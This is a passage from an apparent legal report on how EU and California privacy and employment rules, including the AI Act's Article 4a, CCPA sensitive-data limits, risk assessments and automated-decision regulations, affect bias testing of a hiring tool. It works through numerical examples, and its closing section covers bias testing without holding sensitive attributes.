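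For scraped data, the Council's exception would require roughly what the EDPB's draft already expects, so it would mainly replace a disputed comparison with search engines with a written rule. The change would be greater for data that companies already hold. The hiring vendor's 200,000 applications could come within the exception if the vendor filtered them properly first, whereas today the vendor would need another exception or a thorough clean-up. Extending the exception to such data deserves more scrutiny than it has received, because a company with well-organised records has much less excuse for missing special-category data than one that scrapes the web.

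### What it would mean for fairness work

The new exception would not help the vendor test for bias. Under the Council's June draft, a controller that needs sensitive data for its purpose must use another exception or the bias provisions of the AI Act. If the vendor found 3,000 applications that mention a religious organisation, it would have to delete the references. It could keep them to check whether the model treats those applicants worse only if it had separately met the conditions of Article 4a. The vendor would therefore have to plan any such test before cleaning the data.

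The proposals would more directly affect the lawful basis for such a test, at least for the hiring firm, which would usually rely on legitimate interests. A recital in the June draft lists detecting and removing bias as an example of an interest that benefits both the people concerned and society, and so deserves consideration in the balancing test. If the recital survives, the firm's assessment will be easier to defend.

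Article 88 bis could have the opposite effect. On Cornelißen's reading, the right to object would apply to all AI processing, whatever its lawful basis. Providers that rely on a legal obligation to examine data for bias would then face objections, which they do not today. Noyb reads the article's reference to the right to object as a reminder of existing rights, which would change nothing.

Filtering may itself harm minority groups. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues examined C4, a large collection of web text whose creators had removed every page containing a word on a list of offensive terms. This filter removed 42 per cent of documents in African American English and 32 per cent in Hispanic-aligned English, but only about 6 per cent in White-aligned English. It also removed many harmless pages about gay and lesbian people. The same year, Xu and colleagues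 found that methods for making language models less toxic made them worse at processing African American English.

Those filters targeted offensive language, so the figures do not directly apply to filters for special-category data. But a filter for Article 9 data would look for references to ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation, which minority groups may well mention more often because others treat the majority's characteristics as the default. For example, a CV seldom states that the applicant belongs to the majority.

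The effect on the hiring tool could be considerable. Suppose the vendor deletes every application that mentions a religious or ethnic association. From the earlier set of 2,000, this removes 100 applicants from group A, of whom recruiters had accepted 50, and 300 from group B, of whom they had accepted 160. The removed group B applicants had an above-average acceptance rate because people who run associations tend to have stronger CVs. In the remaining data, the acceptance rate is still 50 per cent for group A (450 of 900) but falls from 40 to 34 per cent for group B (240 of 700). The ratio of group B's rate to group A's falls from 0.80 to 0.69, and a model trained on these data may learn a stronger preference for group A than the recruiters had.

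Deleting only the sensitive sentence would keep all 2,000 applications and the original ratio, but it would disadvantage some applicants more than others. Someone who managed a mosque's accounts would lose evidence of financial experience, while someone who did the same for a tennis club would keep it. Replacing "treasurer of the mosque" with "treasurer of an association" would keep the evidence of experience and hide the religion, though other details might still reveal it.

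Leaving sensitive data in is still risky, because a model can memorise them and can learn to associate a group with the unfavourable decisions in old files. It is better to measure how the filter affects each group before using its output. The vendor could do this without real personal data by running the filter on invented CVs that differ only in the association they mention. To find out how many real applicants from each group the filter removes, and whether recruiters had accepted them, the vendor would need to know their ethnicity or religion. It would then have to satisfy Article 4a, even though the filter is meant to protect privacy.

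## California's right to limit and its exceptions, applied to fairness testing

In Los Angeles, unlike in Amsterdam, the hiring firm can use an adult applicant's ethnicity without an exception or her consent, if it gives notice and keeps the use proportionate. It usually also has to let applicants limit that use afterwards, but the California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations list eight purposes for which a business doesn't have to offer this choice. None of the examples in that list describes a routine fairness test, so the firm has to judge whether the wording covers one.

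### Telling applicants before collecting

The notice at collection must state what data the firm collects and why, whether it sells or shares the data, and how long it will keep each category. The firm may not keep the data longer than reasonably necessary for the disclosed purpose, according to the statute as reproduced in Greenberg Traurig's *California Consumer Privacy Act*.

If the firm gives no notice, it may not collect the data. On a web form, it can put a link to the notice beside the ethnicity question or the submit button, but the link must lead straight to the relevant passage, not to the top of a long privacy policy.

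The firm should state the purpose specifically. An applicant can learn what will happen from "To check every quarter whether our scoring tool selects ethnic groups at different rates", but very little from "To improve our services". Specific wording also helps the firm later, because the clarity of the notice affects whether the use is lawful.

### What applicants would reasonably expect

A business can disclose a purpose and still break the law by pursuing it. Section 1798.100(c) of the Civil Code requires the use to be reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose of collection, or to another disclosed purpose that is compatible with the context. Regulation 7002 ties both purposes to what people would reasonably expect, which depends on their relationship with the business, the kind and amount of data, how the business obtained it, how clear its disclosures were, and how visible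 the role of any outside company is. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Initial Statement of Reasons*, published with the draft rules in 2022, explains that businesses should not be able to rely on unrelated purposes hidden in long, dense privacy policies.

A fairness test that uses answers to a clearly labelled ethnicity question should easily meet the standard. A test that estimates ethnicity from surnames is harder to defend, because applicants gave their names so that the firm could identify and write to them. In a similar example from the regulations, a person who gives her phone number to verify a login does not expect the business to use it for marketing. Applicants gain more from a fairness test than from marketing, but few would foresee the estimate unless the notice mentioned it.

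If the firm also wants to test the tool on older applications that it collected without mentioning fairness, it must disclose the new purpose and show that it is compatible with the original context. Compatibility depends partly on whether the new purpose is among the Act's eight "business purposes", which include debugging, internal research and verifying the quality of a service, and partly on how strongly the two purposes are linked. The link is strong if a business uses the data to repair errors in a service that the person requested, and weak if it uses files from a cloud-storage service to develop unrelated facial recognition. Checking the tool that scored these applicants is close to repairing errors. A vendor that used their files to build a product for predicting which employees will resign would be closer to the facial-recognition example.

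The firm must also consider the minimum data it needs, the harm that using the data could cause, and safeguards such as encryption or automatic deletion. If 780 labels are enough to detect a ten-point gap, it should be able to explain why it uses 2,000. Unlike Article 4a of the AI Act, California's rules do not require the firm to prove that synthetic data would have failed. If a purpose fails these tests, the firm needs consent, which applicants can withdraw at any time.

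California enforces these limits. In July 2025 the state's Attorney General announced a $1.55 million settlement with the health website Healthline. The state alleged, among other things, that Healthline had shared with advertisers the titles of articles suggesting that a reader had received a particular diagnosis, a use that readers would not expect. The hiring firm would face the same objection if its ethnicity labels reached its marketing department.

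### Which uses escape the right to limit

Under section 1798.121, an applicant can at any time direct the firm to limit its use of her sensitive data to what is necessary for the goods or services an average consumer would expect, plus certain other purposes. Regulation 7027(m) lists the eight permitted purposes. The firm need not offer the right to limit if it uses the data only for these purposes, and only as far as is reasonably necessary and proportionate.

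Section 1798.121 refers to only four of the Act's eight business purposes: security and integrity, short-term use, services performed for the business, and verifying or improving quality. It leaves out debugging and internal research for technological development. Both count in favour of a use under regulation 7002, but calling the firm's fairness test "debugging" or "research" does not exempt the test from the right to limit.

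Three of the eight purposes in the regulation are unlikely to cover fairness testing. Investigating security incidents and protecting people's physical safety are unrelated to selection rates. The third, providing the service an applicant expects, is a weak basis because the firm can consider her application without knowing her ethnicity, though it could argue that a fair assessment is part of that service.

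### Investigating claims of discrimination

Point (3) of the regulation covers resisting malicious, deceptive, fraudulent or illegal actions directed at the business or at consumers, and prosecuting those responsible. One of its examples is a business using a consumer's ethnicity to investigate claims of racial discrimination. If a rejected applicant from group B complains, the firm can use ethnicity data to investigate despite any request to limit. The investigator would also need other applicants' ethnicity labels to compare selection rates. But a complaint about one vacancy would not justify using the labels from every vacancy since 2021.

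The words "or at consumers" took effect in January 2026. Prighter's *Requests to Limit Use and Disclosure of Sensitive Personal Information* reproduces an earlier version of the exception that covered only actions directed at the business, wording that fit poorly with an applicant's complaint against that business. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* explains the addition as a clarification that the exception also applies to actions directed at consumers.

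The firm probably cannot rely on point (3) for a quarterly test when nobody has complained, so it needs a better basis. The argument for relying on it is that a tool that unlawfully screens out group B harms consumers, and the firm can detect this only by measuring. But the example concerns claims, and a tool that accidentally disadvantages a group is not obviously "directed at" anyone. "Resist" also applies more naturally to someone else's wrongdoing than to one's own. Nor does the firm yet know that anything illegal has happened, because California allows a gap that results from a job-related requirement. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius draw a similar distinction under the GDPR between concrete claims and possible future ones.

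### Checking the quality of the tool

Point (7) lets a business use sensitive data to check that its products, services and devices work well and safely, and to keep them that way, if it owns or controls them or had them made for it. The example is a car rental company that uses customers' driving licences to test whether its internal software reads them correctly. This closely resembles testing hiring software, since both use real people's sensitive data to find out whether internal software works.

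The scoring tool differs from the rental company's software in two ways. It never receives anyone's ethnicity, whereas the rental software has to read the licence. And a gap in its selection rates may not be an error, as a misread licence plainly is. If the tool selects fewer B applicants for a delivery job because fewer of them can drive, it may be working as intended.

The firm can answer the second point by measuring mistakes as well as selection rates. Suppose that experienced recruiters review the applications and judge 400 people in each group to be qualified. If the tool selected 320 of the qualified A applicants but only 240 of the qualified B applicants, it missed 20 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second. That gap is a defect in quality in the ordinary sense of the word, and the firm cannot find it without the labels.

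A firm that built the tool clearly owns it, but a firm that licenses it from a vendor has to argue that it controls the service because it chooses the cut-off and can switch the tool off.

Point (7) also covers improving a service or device, which could include correcting bias, for example by reweighting past applications before retraining. The clause could also cover general model training, because the regulation does not distinguish between making a tool fairer and making it more accurate. The firm would still have to show that the sensitive data are reasonably necessary. Measuring an ethnic gap requires data on ethnicity, but the firm can train an accurate tool without knowing who belongs to a trade union. The statute also omits internal research, which is another reason to read the improvement clause narrowly for general training.

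### Processing that infers nothing about the applicant

Point (8) covers sensitive data that a business collects or processes for a purpose other than inferring characteristics about a consumer. Section 1798.121(d) of the statute contains the same rule. In the regulation's example, a website uses what people type into a search box to find articles about their health condition, but draws no conclusions about them.

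An inference is something a business derives from other information, so the firm infers nothing when an applicant states her own ethnicity. The test does derive a ratio of 0.80, but that is a fact about the tool, not about her. On the wording alone, point (8) is the purpose on the list that best fits a routine test with self-reported ethnicity.

This exception does not fit estimates from surnames, because the firm infers a characteristic of each applicant. Searching for proxies is a borderline case. The firm trains a model to predict each applicant's ethnicity from their CV, but it already knows their ethnicity and wants to find out whether the CVs reveal it.

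One objection to this reading is that the right to limit would lose much of its value if using self-reported data never involved inference, because data about religion or union membership are nearly always self-reported. Regulation 7027 describes the exceptions as "narrowly tailored". In 2022 the Agency advised businesses that can apply the rules in several ways to choose the one that best serves the purpose of the right, which is to give people meaningful control over their sensitive data. A fairness test can still qualify under a narrower reading that covers self-reported data only when the business uses them to produce results about groups and takes no action towards any individual.

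### Outsourced tests and labels that last a moment

An outsourced fairness test depends on points (7) and (8), just like an internal one. Point (6) covers services performed on behalf of the business, including "analytic services", and a consultancy that calculates the firm's selection rates provides such a service. But if outsourcing were enough, any business could avoid the right to limit by hiring a contractor. The regulations also require a business that receives a request to limit to pass it on to service providers that use the data for purposes outside the list, which would be pointless if everything a service provider did were on the list.

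Point (5), for short-term and transient use, suggests an unusual design. If the tool scores each application as it arrives, the system could add one to a running count, such as "group B, selected", and immediately discard the applicant's ethnicity. It would build no profile and send nothing to a third party. The regulation's example concerns advertising, but the wording is not limited to advertising. However, nobody could later check the count or rerun the test with a different measure.

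| Use of ethnicity data | Closest purpose in regulation 7027(m) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Investigating a complaint | (3) Illegal actions | The regulation's own example |
| Routine test with self-reported ethnicity | (8) No inference, or (7) quality | The wording fits, but no example covers it |
| Routine test with estimates from surnames | (7) Quality | By analogy only, since (8) does not fit |
| Reweighting training data to correct bias | (7) Improving a service | Arguable if the firm owns or controls the tool |
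| General training for accuracy | (7) Improving a service | Weak, because the firm seldom needs the sensitive data |

### Why the firm should offer the choice anyway

A firm that relies on points (7) and (8) does not have to offer the right to limit on its website if its privacy policy states that it uses sensitive data only for exempt purposes. But the Agency or a court may decide that a use is not exempt. Under regulation 7014, if a business collected sensitive data without posting a notice of the right to limit, it may not use that data for any purpose outside the list unless the person consents.

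Suppose the firm collects 2,000 ethnicity labels in a year without posting the notice, and the Agency then rejects its reading. The firm would have to get consent from all 2,000 people before it could use the labels in another test. If it had posted the notice, it would have lost the use of labels only from people who asked to limit.

A firm that posts the notice effectively gives up the exceptions for routine tests. An applicant who is told that the firm has limited the use of her ethnicity would have good reason to complain if the firm then used it in the next quarter's ratio under point (8). Most firms can reasonably accept this, because they keep the labels of everyone who doesn't ask them to limit use. They can still rely on point (3) when someone complains of discrimination, if the notice explains this.

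### What happens when an applicant limits

The firm must put a conspicuous link titled "Limit the Use of My Sensitive Personal Information", or a combined link for all privacy choices, in the header or footer of its home page. It must offer at least two ways of making the request, and a cookie banner alone is not acceptable. The firm cannot require the applicant to open an account or prove her identity, though it may ask for her name to find the record. It also may not retaliate against her, for example by marking down her application.

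After receiving the request, the firm must stop using the data for purposes outside the list as soon as feasible, and within 15 business days at the latest. If it could filter out her record the same day, it may not run one more test with it first. It must also tell its service providers to stop. Since January 2026, it must give her a way to confirm that it has processed the request.

The firm must then wait at least 12 months before asking her to change her mind. During that time, its quarterly monitoring will produce about four ratios without her data. If she applies for another job there in that period, asking her ethnicity again for the same test would look very much like asking her to change her mind, so the firm would do better to leave the question out. An exception covers transactions that require the sensitive data, but the firm can process a job application without using her ethnicity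 to test its tool.

If she opts back in, the firm must have her first ask to opt in and then separately confirm her choice. The Act defines consent much as the GDPR does, and accepting general terms of use does not count.

If a firm knows that a job applicant is under 16, the right to limit may cover all of the applicant's personal information, according to *7 Things to Know Before 2026 CCPA Updates Take Effect* by CalPrivacy (a newer name for the Agency). A 15-year-old could therefore remove herself from a test for sex bias, which an adult could not do.

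A request to limit can also affect a model, as withdrawing consent can in Amsterdam. Since January 2025 the Act's definition of personal information has covered information in AI systems that can output it. If the firm trained a language model on her file and the model can reveal her ethnicity, the firm still holds sensitive information about her in the model. The firm would have to prevent the model from using or revealing that information outside the listed purposes.

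### How requests to limit change the sample

In the running example, the tool selects 500 of 1,000 A applicants and 400 of 1,000 B applicants, a selection-rate ratio of 0.80. Suppose a newspaper reports that the tool may be biased, and 10 per cent of the 400 selected B applicants and 40 per cent of the 600 rejected B applicants then limit the use of their data. No A applicant does.

The firm may now use the labels of 360 selected and 360 rejected B applicants, which gives a selection rate of 50 per cent. The ratio is 1.0, so the gap has disappeared even though the tool has not changed. Only 280 of the 2,000 labels are missing, far fewer than a firm that depends on consent would lose.

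The firm can at least calculate bounds. Its test is missing 40 selected and 240 rejected people. If all the missing selected applicants belonged to A and all the missing rejected ones to B, the ratio would be 0.72. In the reverse case, it would be 1.31. That range is much narrower than the 0.30 to 3.7 in the Amsterdam example, but it still includes both a serious disadvantage and a clear advantage for B.

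A better remedy is to give applicants a more precise choice. The regulations let a business offer people the option to allow specific uses, as long as it also offers a single option to limit all uses. The firm could add an option such as "Limit all uses except testing for discrimination". If half of those 280 people chose it, the test would include 380 selected and 480 rejected B applicants. The ratio would be 0.88, which is still too favourable but closer to the true ratio. Half may be optimistic, because people who distrust the firm enough to limit the use of their data may be reluctant to allow any exception.

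The Act also lets a business pay people for providing personal information, if it explains the terms, obtains consent and does not use coercive or unreasonable incentives. The Agency gives the example of a gift card in exchange for a survey. The firm could offer applicants a gift card for answering the ethnicity question. This would help most with those who would otherwise leave it blank.

The right to limit restricts what the firm does with the labels but does not require it to erase them. If a B applicant later complains of discrimination, the firm can use the labels of all 1,000 B applicants under point (3), as long as it still has a good reason to hold them and the investigation needs them. It would then find a ratio of 0.80, after months of reporting 1.0. Applicants who want the labels erased have to make a separate deletion request, which has its own exceptions.

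### Who may run the test

In Amsterdam, Article 4a prevents the firm from sending labelled records to other parties, but in Los Angeles the firm may send them to an outside company under a written contract. That company can be a *service provider*, which processes the data on the firm's behalf, or a *contractor*, which receives data for a business purpose without necessarily working on the firm's behalf and must certify that it understands the restrictions. An independent auditor fits the definition of contractor better because she is supposed to reach her own conclusions.

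Regulation 7051 sets out what a contract with a service provider or contractor must contain. The contract must describe the specific purpose, so "services under this agreement" is too vague, while "calculating selection rates by ethnicity for the scoring tool each quarter" would do. It must forbid the recipient from selling the data, using them for other purposes or, with some exceptions, combining them with data from other sources. It must also give the firm the right to check compliance and stop unauthorised use. Of the Act's business purposes, verifying the quality of a service is a better fit than the only one that mentions auditing, which concerns advertisements and so should not be used here.

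Under regulation 7050, a service provider may also use the data internally to build or improve the services it provides to the business, even if the contract does not mention this. It may not use the data to perform services for anyone else. For example, an email marketing company can study how one client's customers respond and use the results to improve its service for all its clients, but it cannot use that client's mailing list for another client.

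By analogy, the vendor of the hiring tool could study the Los Angeles firm's labelled records, find that the tool undervalues a kind of experience, and correct the tool for every employer that uses it. It could not use the same records to prepare a fairness report for a competitor. It is less clear whether the vendor could merge labelled records from fifty employers to retrain the tool. The email example supports doing so, since the improved service goes to everyone, but the contract's restriction on combining data weighs against it. The vendor could avoid the problem by testing each employer's records separately and pooling the totals.

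A request to limit binds the vendor only after the firm passes it on, and only if the vendor actually knows that the data are sensitive. The vendor would almost certainly know this about a column headed "ethnicity", but may well not know that a CV mentions a church choir on its second page.

A recipient without a compliant contract is neither a service provider nor a contractor, so disclosing the data to it may count as a sale. The Act defines a sale as providing personal information to a third party for money or "other valuable consideration". For example, a firm that lets a vendor keep labelled records in exchange for a free audit or a licence discount may have sold its applicants' ethnicity data, even if it sees the exchange as a fairness project.

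A firm that sells applicants' data must offer them a right to opt out. It may not sell data that it collected while it had no notice of that right posted, unless they consent. If the notice at collection stated that the firm does not sell sensitive data, the notice was wrong. The recipient may not use the data without the contract that regulation 7053 requires for third parties.

A firm that signs a contract with its vendor but never enforces it, and never checks or tests the vendor's systems, may be unable to argue later that it had no reason to suspect misuse. The Agency has already acted on vendor contracts in another industry. Alston & Bird's *Key Takeaways from CPPA’s Recent Settlement with an Automotive Manufacturer* (2025) reports that in March 2025 the Agency published an order requiring a car manufacturer to pay $632,500 and, among other changes, to ensure that it had proper contracts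 with its advertising technology vendors.

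## California's risk assessments, automated-decision rules and anti-discrimination regulations

Two sets of California regulations adopted in 2025 also affect the Los Angeles office's fairness test. The state's employment regulations, in force since 1 October 2025, make a lack of bias testing relevant evidence in a discrimination case. The privacy regulations, in force since 1 January 2026, require a business to assess the risks before it processes sensitive personal information, even to look for bias. The law firm Fisher Phillips explains in *New California Regs Will Impact Your AI and Privacy Policies* that the privacy regulations add to the employment regulations, so the hiring firm has to follow both.

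### When a fairness test needs a risk assessment

California's Office of Administrative Law approved the privacy regulations on 22 September 2025, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. Article 10 requires a risk assessment before a business starts any of these activities:

- selling or sharing personal information
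- processing sensitive personal information
- using automated decisionmaking technology for a significant decision, such as hiring or lending
- inferring traits such as ability or reliability from systematic observation of job applicants, workers or students
- inferring such traits from a person's presence in a sensitive location, such as a clinic or a place of worship
- processing personal information to train technology for significant decisions, for recognising faces or emotions, or for identifying or profiling people by their bodies

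The rule on sensitive data therefore requires a risk assessment for a fairness test by ethnicity, but not for one by adults' sex or age. The regulations exempt sensitive data about employees and contractors that a business uses solely for tasks such as payroll, benefits or accommodating a disability. This exemption does not cover job applicants or mention fairness testing.

Correcting bias can also require a risk assessment, because the regulations define training to include adjusting an algorithm's parameters and revising the datasets fed into it. A vendor that trains a hiring tool on personal information needs an assessment if it lets others use the tool for hiring or advertises it for that purpose, even if the vendor never uses the tool to hire anyone.

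### What the firm must weigh and record

The firm uses the assessment to determine whether the risks to people's privacy outweigh the benefits to them, the firm, other stakeholders and the public. It must state a specific purpose and identify the minimum data it needs. It must also describe how it will collect the data and how long it will keep them, roughly how many people they concern, what it has told those people and who will receive the data. If it is assessing the scoring tool itself, it must also explain the tool's logic and how the firm uses the scores.

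In the running example, the firm could list as a benefit of the test that, if the tool's selection ratio of 0.80 reflects bias, correcting it could lead to interviews for about 100 more B applicants. The main risks are a leak of 2,000 people's ethnicity data and the distress this could cause. Possible safeguards include encryption, separate storage and techniques that compute totals without exposing individual records. The firm may invite outside experts on bias to take part, but does not have to.

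The California Privacy Protection Agency lists unlawful discrimination among the negative impacts that a business may consider. An assessment of the scoring tool should therefore address whether the tool discriminates. A fairness test would answer that question, but Article 10 does not require the firm to run one.

The written report must contain the purpose, the data, the safeguards and the decision whether to go ahead, but unlike the assessment, it need not cover the benefits and negative impacts. An investigator who demands the report may therefore learn what the firm decided but not why it thought the risks acceptable.

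| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Assess new processing | Before it starts |
| Assess processing that began before 2026 and continues | 31 December 2027 |
| Review an assessment | At least every three years |
| Update it after a material change, such as a new purpose | As soon as feasible, within 45 days |
| Send the Agency information on assessments from 2026 and 2027 | 1 April 2028 |
| Hand over a full report on request | Within 30 days |

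The routine submission contains little more than the number of assessments, the categories of data and an executive's attestation under penalty of perjury. The firm must keep each assessment for five years or as long as the processing continues, whichever is longer.

One assessment can cover a series of similar activities, so the firm does not need a new one for each quarterly test. Retraining the tool on the same labels has a different purpose and different risks, so it would need at least an update to the assessment. The firm can also reuse an assessment it wrote for another law, such as a European impact assessment, if it adds whatever is missing.

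A vendor whose hiring technology was trained on personal information must give the firm all the facts it has that the firm needs for its own assessment. If the vendor knows that its tool selects fewer B applicants, it surely must disclose that. But a vendor that has never measured the gap has no such fact to disclose.

### Notice, opt-out and access when software decides

Article 11 covers automated decisionmaking technology that a business uses for significant decisions. It applies only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decisionmaking, meaning that the business acts on the output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

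The Los Angeles office interviews everyone above a cut-off, so the tool alone turns away the other 1,100 applicants. The regulations' examples of automated decisionmaking technology include software that screens CVs to determine whom to hire, so Article 11 very probably applies. It would not apply if a recruiter read every application, understood the score and could overrule it. Having a recruiter approve a list of rejections would not be enough.

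The firm must give applicants a notice before or when it collects the data it will score. The notice must explain the specific decision, how the tool reaches its output, and how the firm will assess people who opt out. If an applicant opts out after scoring has begun, the firm must stop using the tool on her data within 15 business days. She can also ask how the tool processed her data and what the outcome was. The firm does not have to tell her the selection rate for her ethnic group, though it may volunteer overall statistics.

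The firm need not offer the opt-out if it lets applicants appeal to a person with authority to overturn the decision. A separate exception for hiring applies if the firm uses the tool solely to assess applicants' ability to do the job, and the tool works for that purpose and does "not unlawfully discriminate based upon protected characteristics". A firm that relies on this exception must identify it in the notice.

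The hiring exception does not require a test, but the firm can hardly know whether it qualifies without one. Suppose the ratio of 0.80 comes entirely from the tool's preference for applicants with a driving licence. The exception can still apply if the job involves deliveries, but it probably cannot for a desk job, in which case the firm has wrongly denied the opt-out to all 2,000 applicants, including those from group A.

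If the firm offers the opt-out, it has to include the alternative process in its fairness monitoring. Suppose 200 group B applicants opt out, and the tool would have selected 40 of them. It now selects 360 of the remaining 800, or 45 per cent, and the ratio rises to 0.90 even though the tool has not changed. Whether group B is better off depends on how the recruiters treat the 200 who opted out.

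### What the Agency cut from the 2024 draft

The California Privacy Protection Agency's October 2024 draft, *Proposed Text of Regulations*, went much further on both training and testing.

| Subject | October 2024 draft | Regulations in force |
|---|---|---|
| Technology covered | Also technology whose output is a key factor in a human decision | Only technology that decides without human involvement |
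| Training that needs a risk assessment | Technology *capable* of listed uses, including deepfakes and generative models | Technology that the business *intends* for a shorter list of uses |
| Opting out of training | A right with no exceptions, for most of those uses | No such right |
| Testing, in the risk assessment | The business must state whether it evaluated the technology for discrimination | Anti-discrimination policies are one optional safeguard |
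| Exception for hiring | The business has evaluated the technology and adopted safeguards | The technology does not unlawfully discriminate |
| Risks that outweigh benefits | The business must not process the data | Restricting or prohibiting the processing is the "goal" |

Under the draft, applicants could have kept their records out of the hiring tool's training data and, because the draft defined training broadly, out of bias correction too. Under the final text, an adult applicant who objects to either use must rely mainly on the right to limit, which covers only her sensitive data.

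The final wording of the hiring exception is stricter than the draft for some firms and looser for others. A firm that tested carefully but missed a bias against a small group might have kept the exception under the draft, but loses it under the final text. A firm that never tests can now rely on the exception if its tool happens to be lawful. Applicants lose some protection, because a firm relying on the draft exception would have had an evaluation that a regulator could ask to see.

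The California Privacy Protection Agency said that a narrower definition of automated decision-making technology would simplify compliance and bring California closer to other jurisdictions. It added that it might revisit the definition later. Consumer Reports (2025), a consumer advocacy organisation, called the reduced scope and the loss of key protections disappointing. The final rules still impose "extensive new obligations", according to the Future of Privacy Forum (2025), a think tank.

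### The 2024 laws on training data

Assembly Bill 1008, one of two 2024 statutes that apply directly to training data, brought AI systems into the CCPA's definition of personal information in January 2025. If a language model can reproduce part of an applicant's CV, her rights to see, correct and delete her data can extend to the model, as can her right to limit. The amendment does not explain how a business should delete one person's data from a trained model.

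Assembly Bill 2013 requires developers who make generative AI available to Californians to publish a summary of its training data. The duty began on 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since the start of 2022. The summary must describe the sources and types of data, and state whether the data include personal information and whether and why the developer cleaned or modified them. A tool that only produces a score is not generative AI, but a vendor's language model that writes summaries of CVs would be.

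The summary does not have to report how many people from each ethnic group are in the data. If a vendor's privacy filter removed far more group B applicants than group A applicants, the vendor would have to disclose the cleaning and its purpose, but not that it removed more applicants from one group.

### How testing affects a discrimination claim

The California Civil Rights Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025) applies the state's Fair Employment and Housing Act to hiring software. It goes further than the privacy regulations by covering employers with at least five employees and state and local governments of any size, so a city that is exempt from the CCPA must comply. It also goes further by covering software that only "facilitates" a human decision, so the firm cannot avoid these rules by having a recruiter review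 the scores.

A vendor that screens applicants on an employer's behalf can count as the employer's agent, and therefore as an employer itself. Liability is less clear for a company that only develops the software. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Hiring Bias Rules Adopted By California Civil Rights Board* (2025), the Council left the extent of that liability to the legislature.

Using an automated system that discriminates on a protected basis is unlawful unless the employer has a defence. For a claim or a defence, "evidence, or the lack of evidence, of anti-bias testing" is relevant, as are the quality, effectiveness, recency and scope of the testing, its results, and the employer's response to them.

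California's AI employment regulations do not require anti-bias testing, although *California Approves Landmark AI Employment Regulations* (Waddell, Rosenquist and colleagues, 2025), from the law firm Littler, lists it among the requirements. An employer does not break the rule by using an untested tool that treats everyone lawfully, and one that tests can still face claims. Bloomberg Law reported that Council members stressed that the regulations adapt existing law and do not create new law.

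Suppose a rejected B applicant sues over a desk job. If the firm never tested the tool, she can cite that failure, though she still has to prove discrimination. If the firm tested, found a ratio of 0.80 and did nothing, her case is probably stronger, because she can show that it knew about the disparity. If the firm dropped the licence requirement and tested again, it has useful evidence in its defence. The rule therefore reduces, but does not remove, the advantage that a firm unwilling to change its tool may see in not testing.

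The 2025 text also explicitly applies California's existing adverse-impact rule, including the business necessity defence, to automated systems. Because the text specifically cites the 1978 version of the federal guidelines, the federal government's decision to rescind them probably does not change the Californian standard.

### The ethnicity records that employers must keep

California's employment regulations also require employers to keep data on each applicant's race, sex and national origin, unless another law prohibits it. Any form that asks for these details must be separate or detachable from the application, and employers may not base a decision on whether someone filled it in. The Los Angeles office must therefore keep much of the data that the Amsterdam office needs a special exception to collect, although some applicants will leave the form blank.

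The 2025 amendments raised the retention period for employment records from two years to four and applied it to "automated-decision system data", which includes applicants' data, the tool's outputs and any data used to customise the tool for a particular employer. Once the employer knows of a complaint, it must keep the relevant records, including the applications of everyone who competed for the same position, until the case is over.

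In Amsterdam, Article 4a of the EU's AI Act requires the firm to delete ethnicity labels once it has corrected the bias. If the Amsterdam office tests applicants from both cities, it must delete its copy of the Californian labels while the Los Angeles office keeps the originals. Running a separate test in each office and exchanging only totals would be simpler.

The duty to collect data does not cover religion, disability, age or sexual orientation, although the discrimination rules do. Asking about disability is especially risky because automated assessments that elicit information about a disability may be unlawful medical inquiries, according to the California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025). A court could therefore consider that a firm did not test for disability bias even though the firm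 had no ready way to obtain the labels.

### Where the two sets of rules conflict

The privacy regulations mostly affect how the firm tests for ethnic disparities, not whether it can. The firm needs a risk assessment even if it skips the test, because the records it must keep already contain sensitive personal information. Adding a quarterly test means updating that assessment and the privacy notice, which costs little compared with a discrimination claim.

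The four-year retention period is fairly easy to reconcile with privacy law. The CCPA limits how long a business can keep data, but a legal duty is a good reason to keep it, and the Act lets a business refuse a deletion request when it needs the data to meet a legal obligation. The employment regulations let the firm keep statistical summaries instead of the original identification forms, but deleting the forms early is risky because a separate provision requires employers to preserve applicants' identification information for four years.

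But data minimisation can weaken the firm's defence. Suppose the firm concludes in its risk assessment that 780 labels are enough, because they would probably reveal a ten-point gap between the groups. If the true gap is five points, a test of that size would detect it less than a third of the time. A claimant could use the assessment to argue that the test was poor.

The hardest conflict arises when applicants limit the use of their sensitive data. In the earlier example, such requests raised the measured ratio from 0.80 to 1.0, so a firm that honoured them could believe its tool was fair. The employment regulations require the data "unless otherwise prohibited by law", while the CCPA does not restrict a business's ability to comply with other laws, so each defers to the other.

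The firm can reasonably argue that it may still count those applicants. It may keep their records despite a request to limit, and the 1978 guidelines call for it to record selection results by group, so calculating the ratio is arguably part of complying with employment law. This may be a better basis than any of the eight exempt purposes in the privacy regulations, but the firm would still be using applicants' data after telling them it had limited that use. Until a regulator or court decides the question, it would be safer to explain the calculation in the notice and to calculate the ratio with and without the applicants who made that request.

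The argument does not extend easily to bias correction. The employment regulations require the identification data "for recordkeeping purposes only", and they restrict coding application forms by protected group, except for recordkeeping or statistical purposes or under a recognised defence. Weights that correct bias mark each old application by group in order to change the tool rather than to keep a record. The regulations recognise a "bona fide affirmative action or non-discrimination plan", so a firm that wants to retrain its tool on these labels should first adopt such a plan in writing.

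## Testing for bias without holding the sensitive attribute

Many of these conflicts would ease if the hiring firm could find the ratio of 0.80 without a list of who belongs to which group. The Amsterdam office would have no labels to delete, and the Los Angeles office could leave its identification forms locked away. A firm that relies on Article 4a of the AI Act has to consider such methods anyway, because the article permits the use of ethnicity data only if other data would be insufficient.

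Several methods come close. They differ mainly in who handles the ethnicity of real people, because somebody usually does.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Who handles real people's ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates from names and addresses | Surnames, addresses, population tables | A probability for each applicant | The firm, as a guess |
| Clustering without group labels | The tool's inputs and decisions | A description of the people it treats worst | Nobody |
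| Totals from a statistics office | A list of people and results | Counts for each group | The statistics office |
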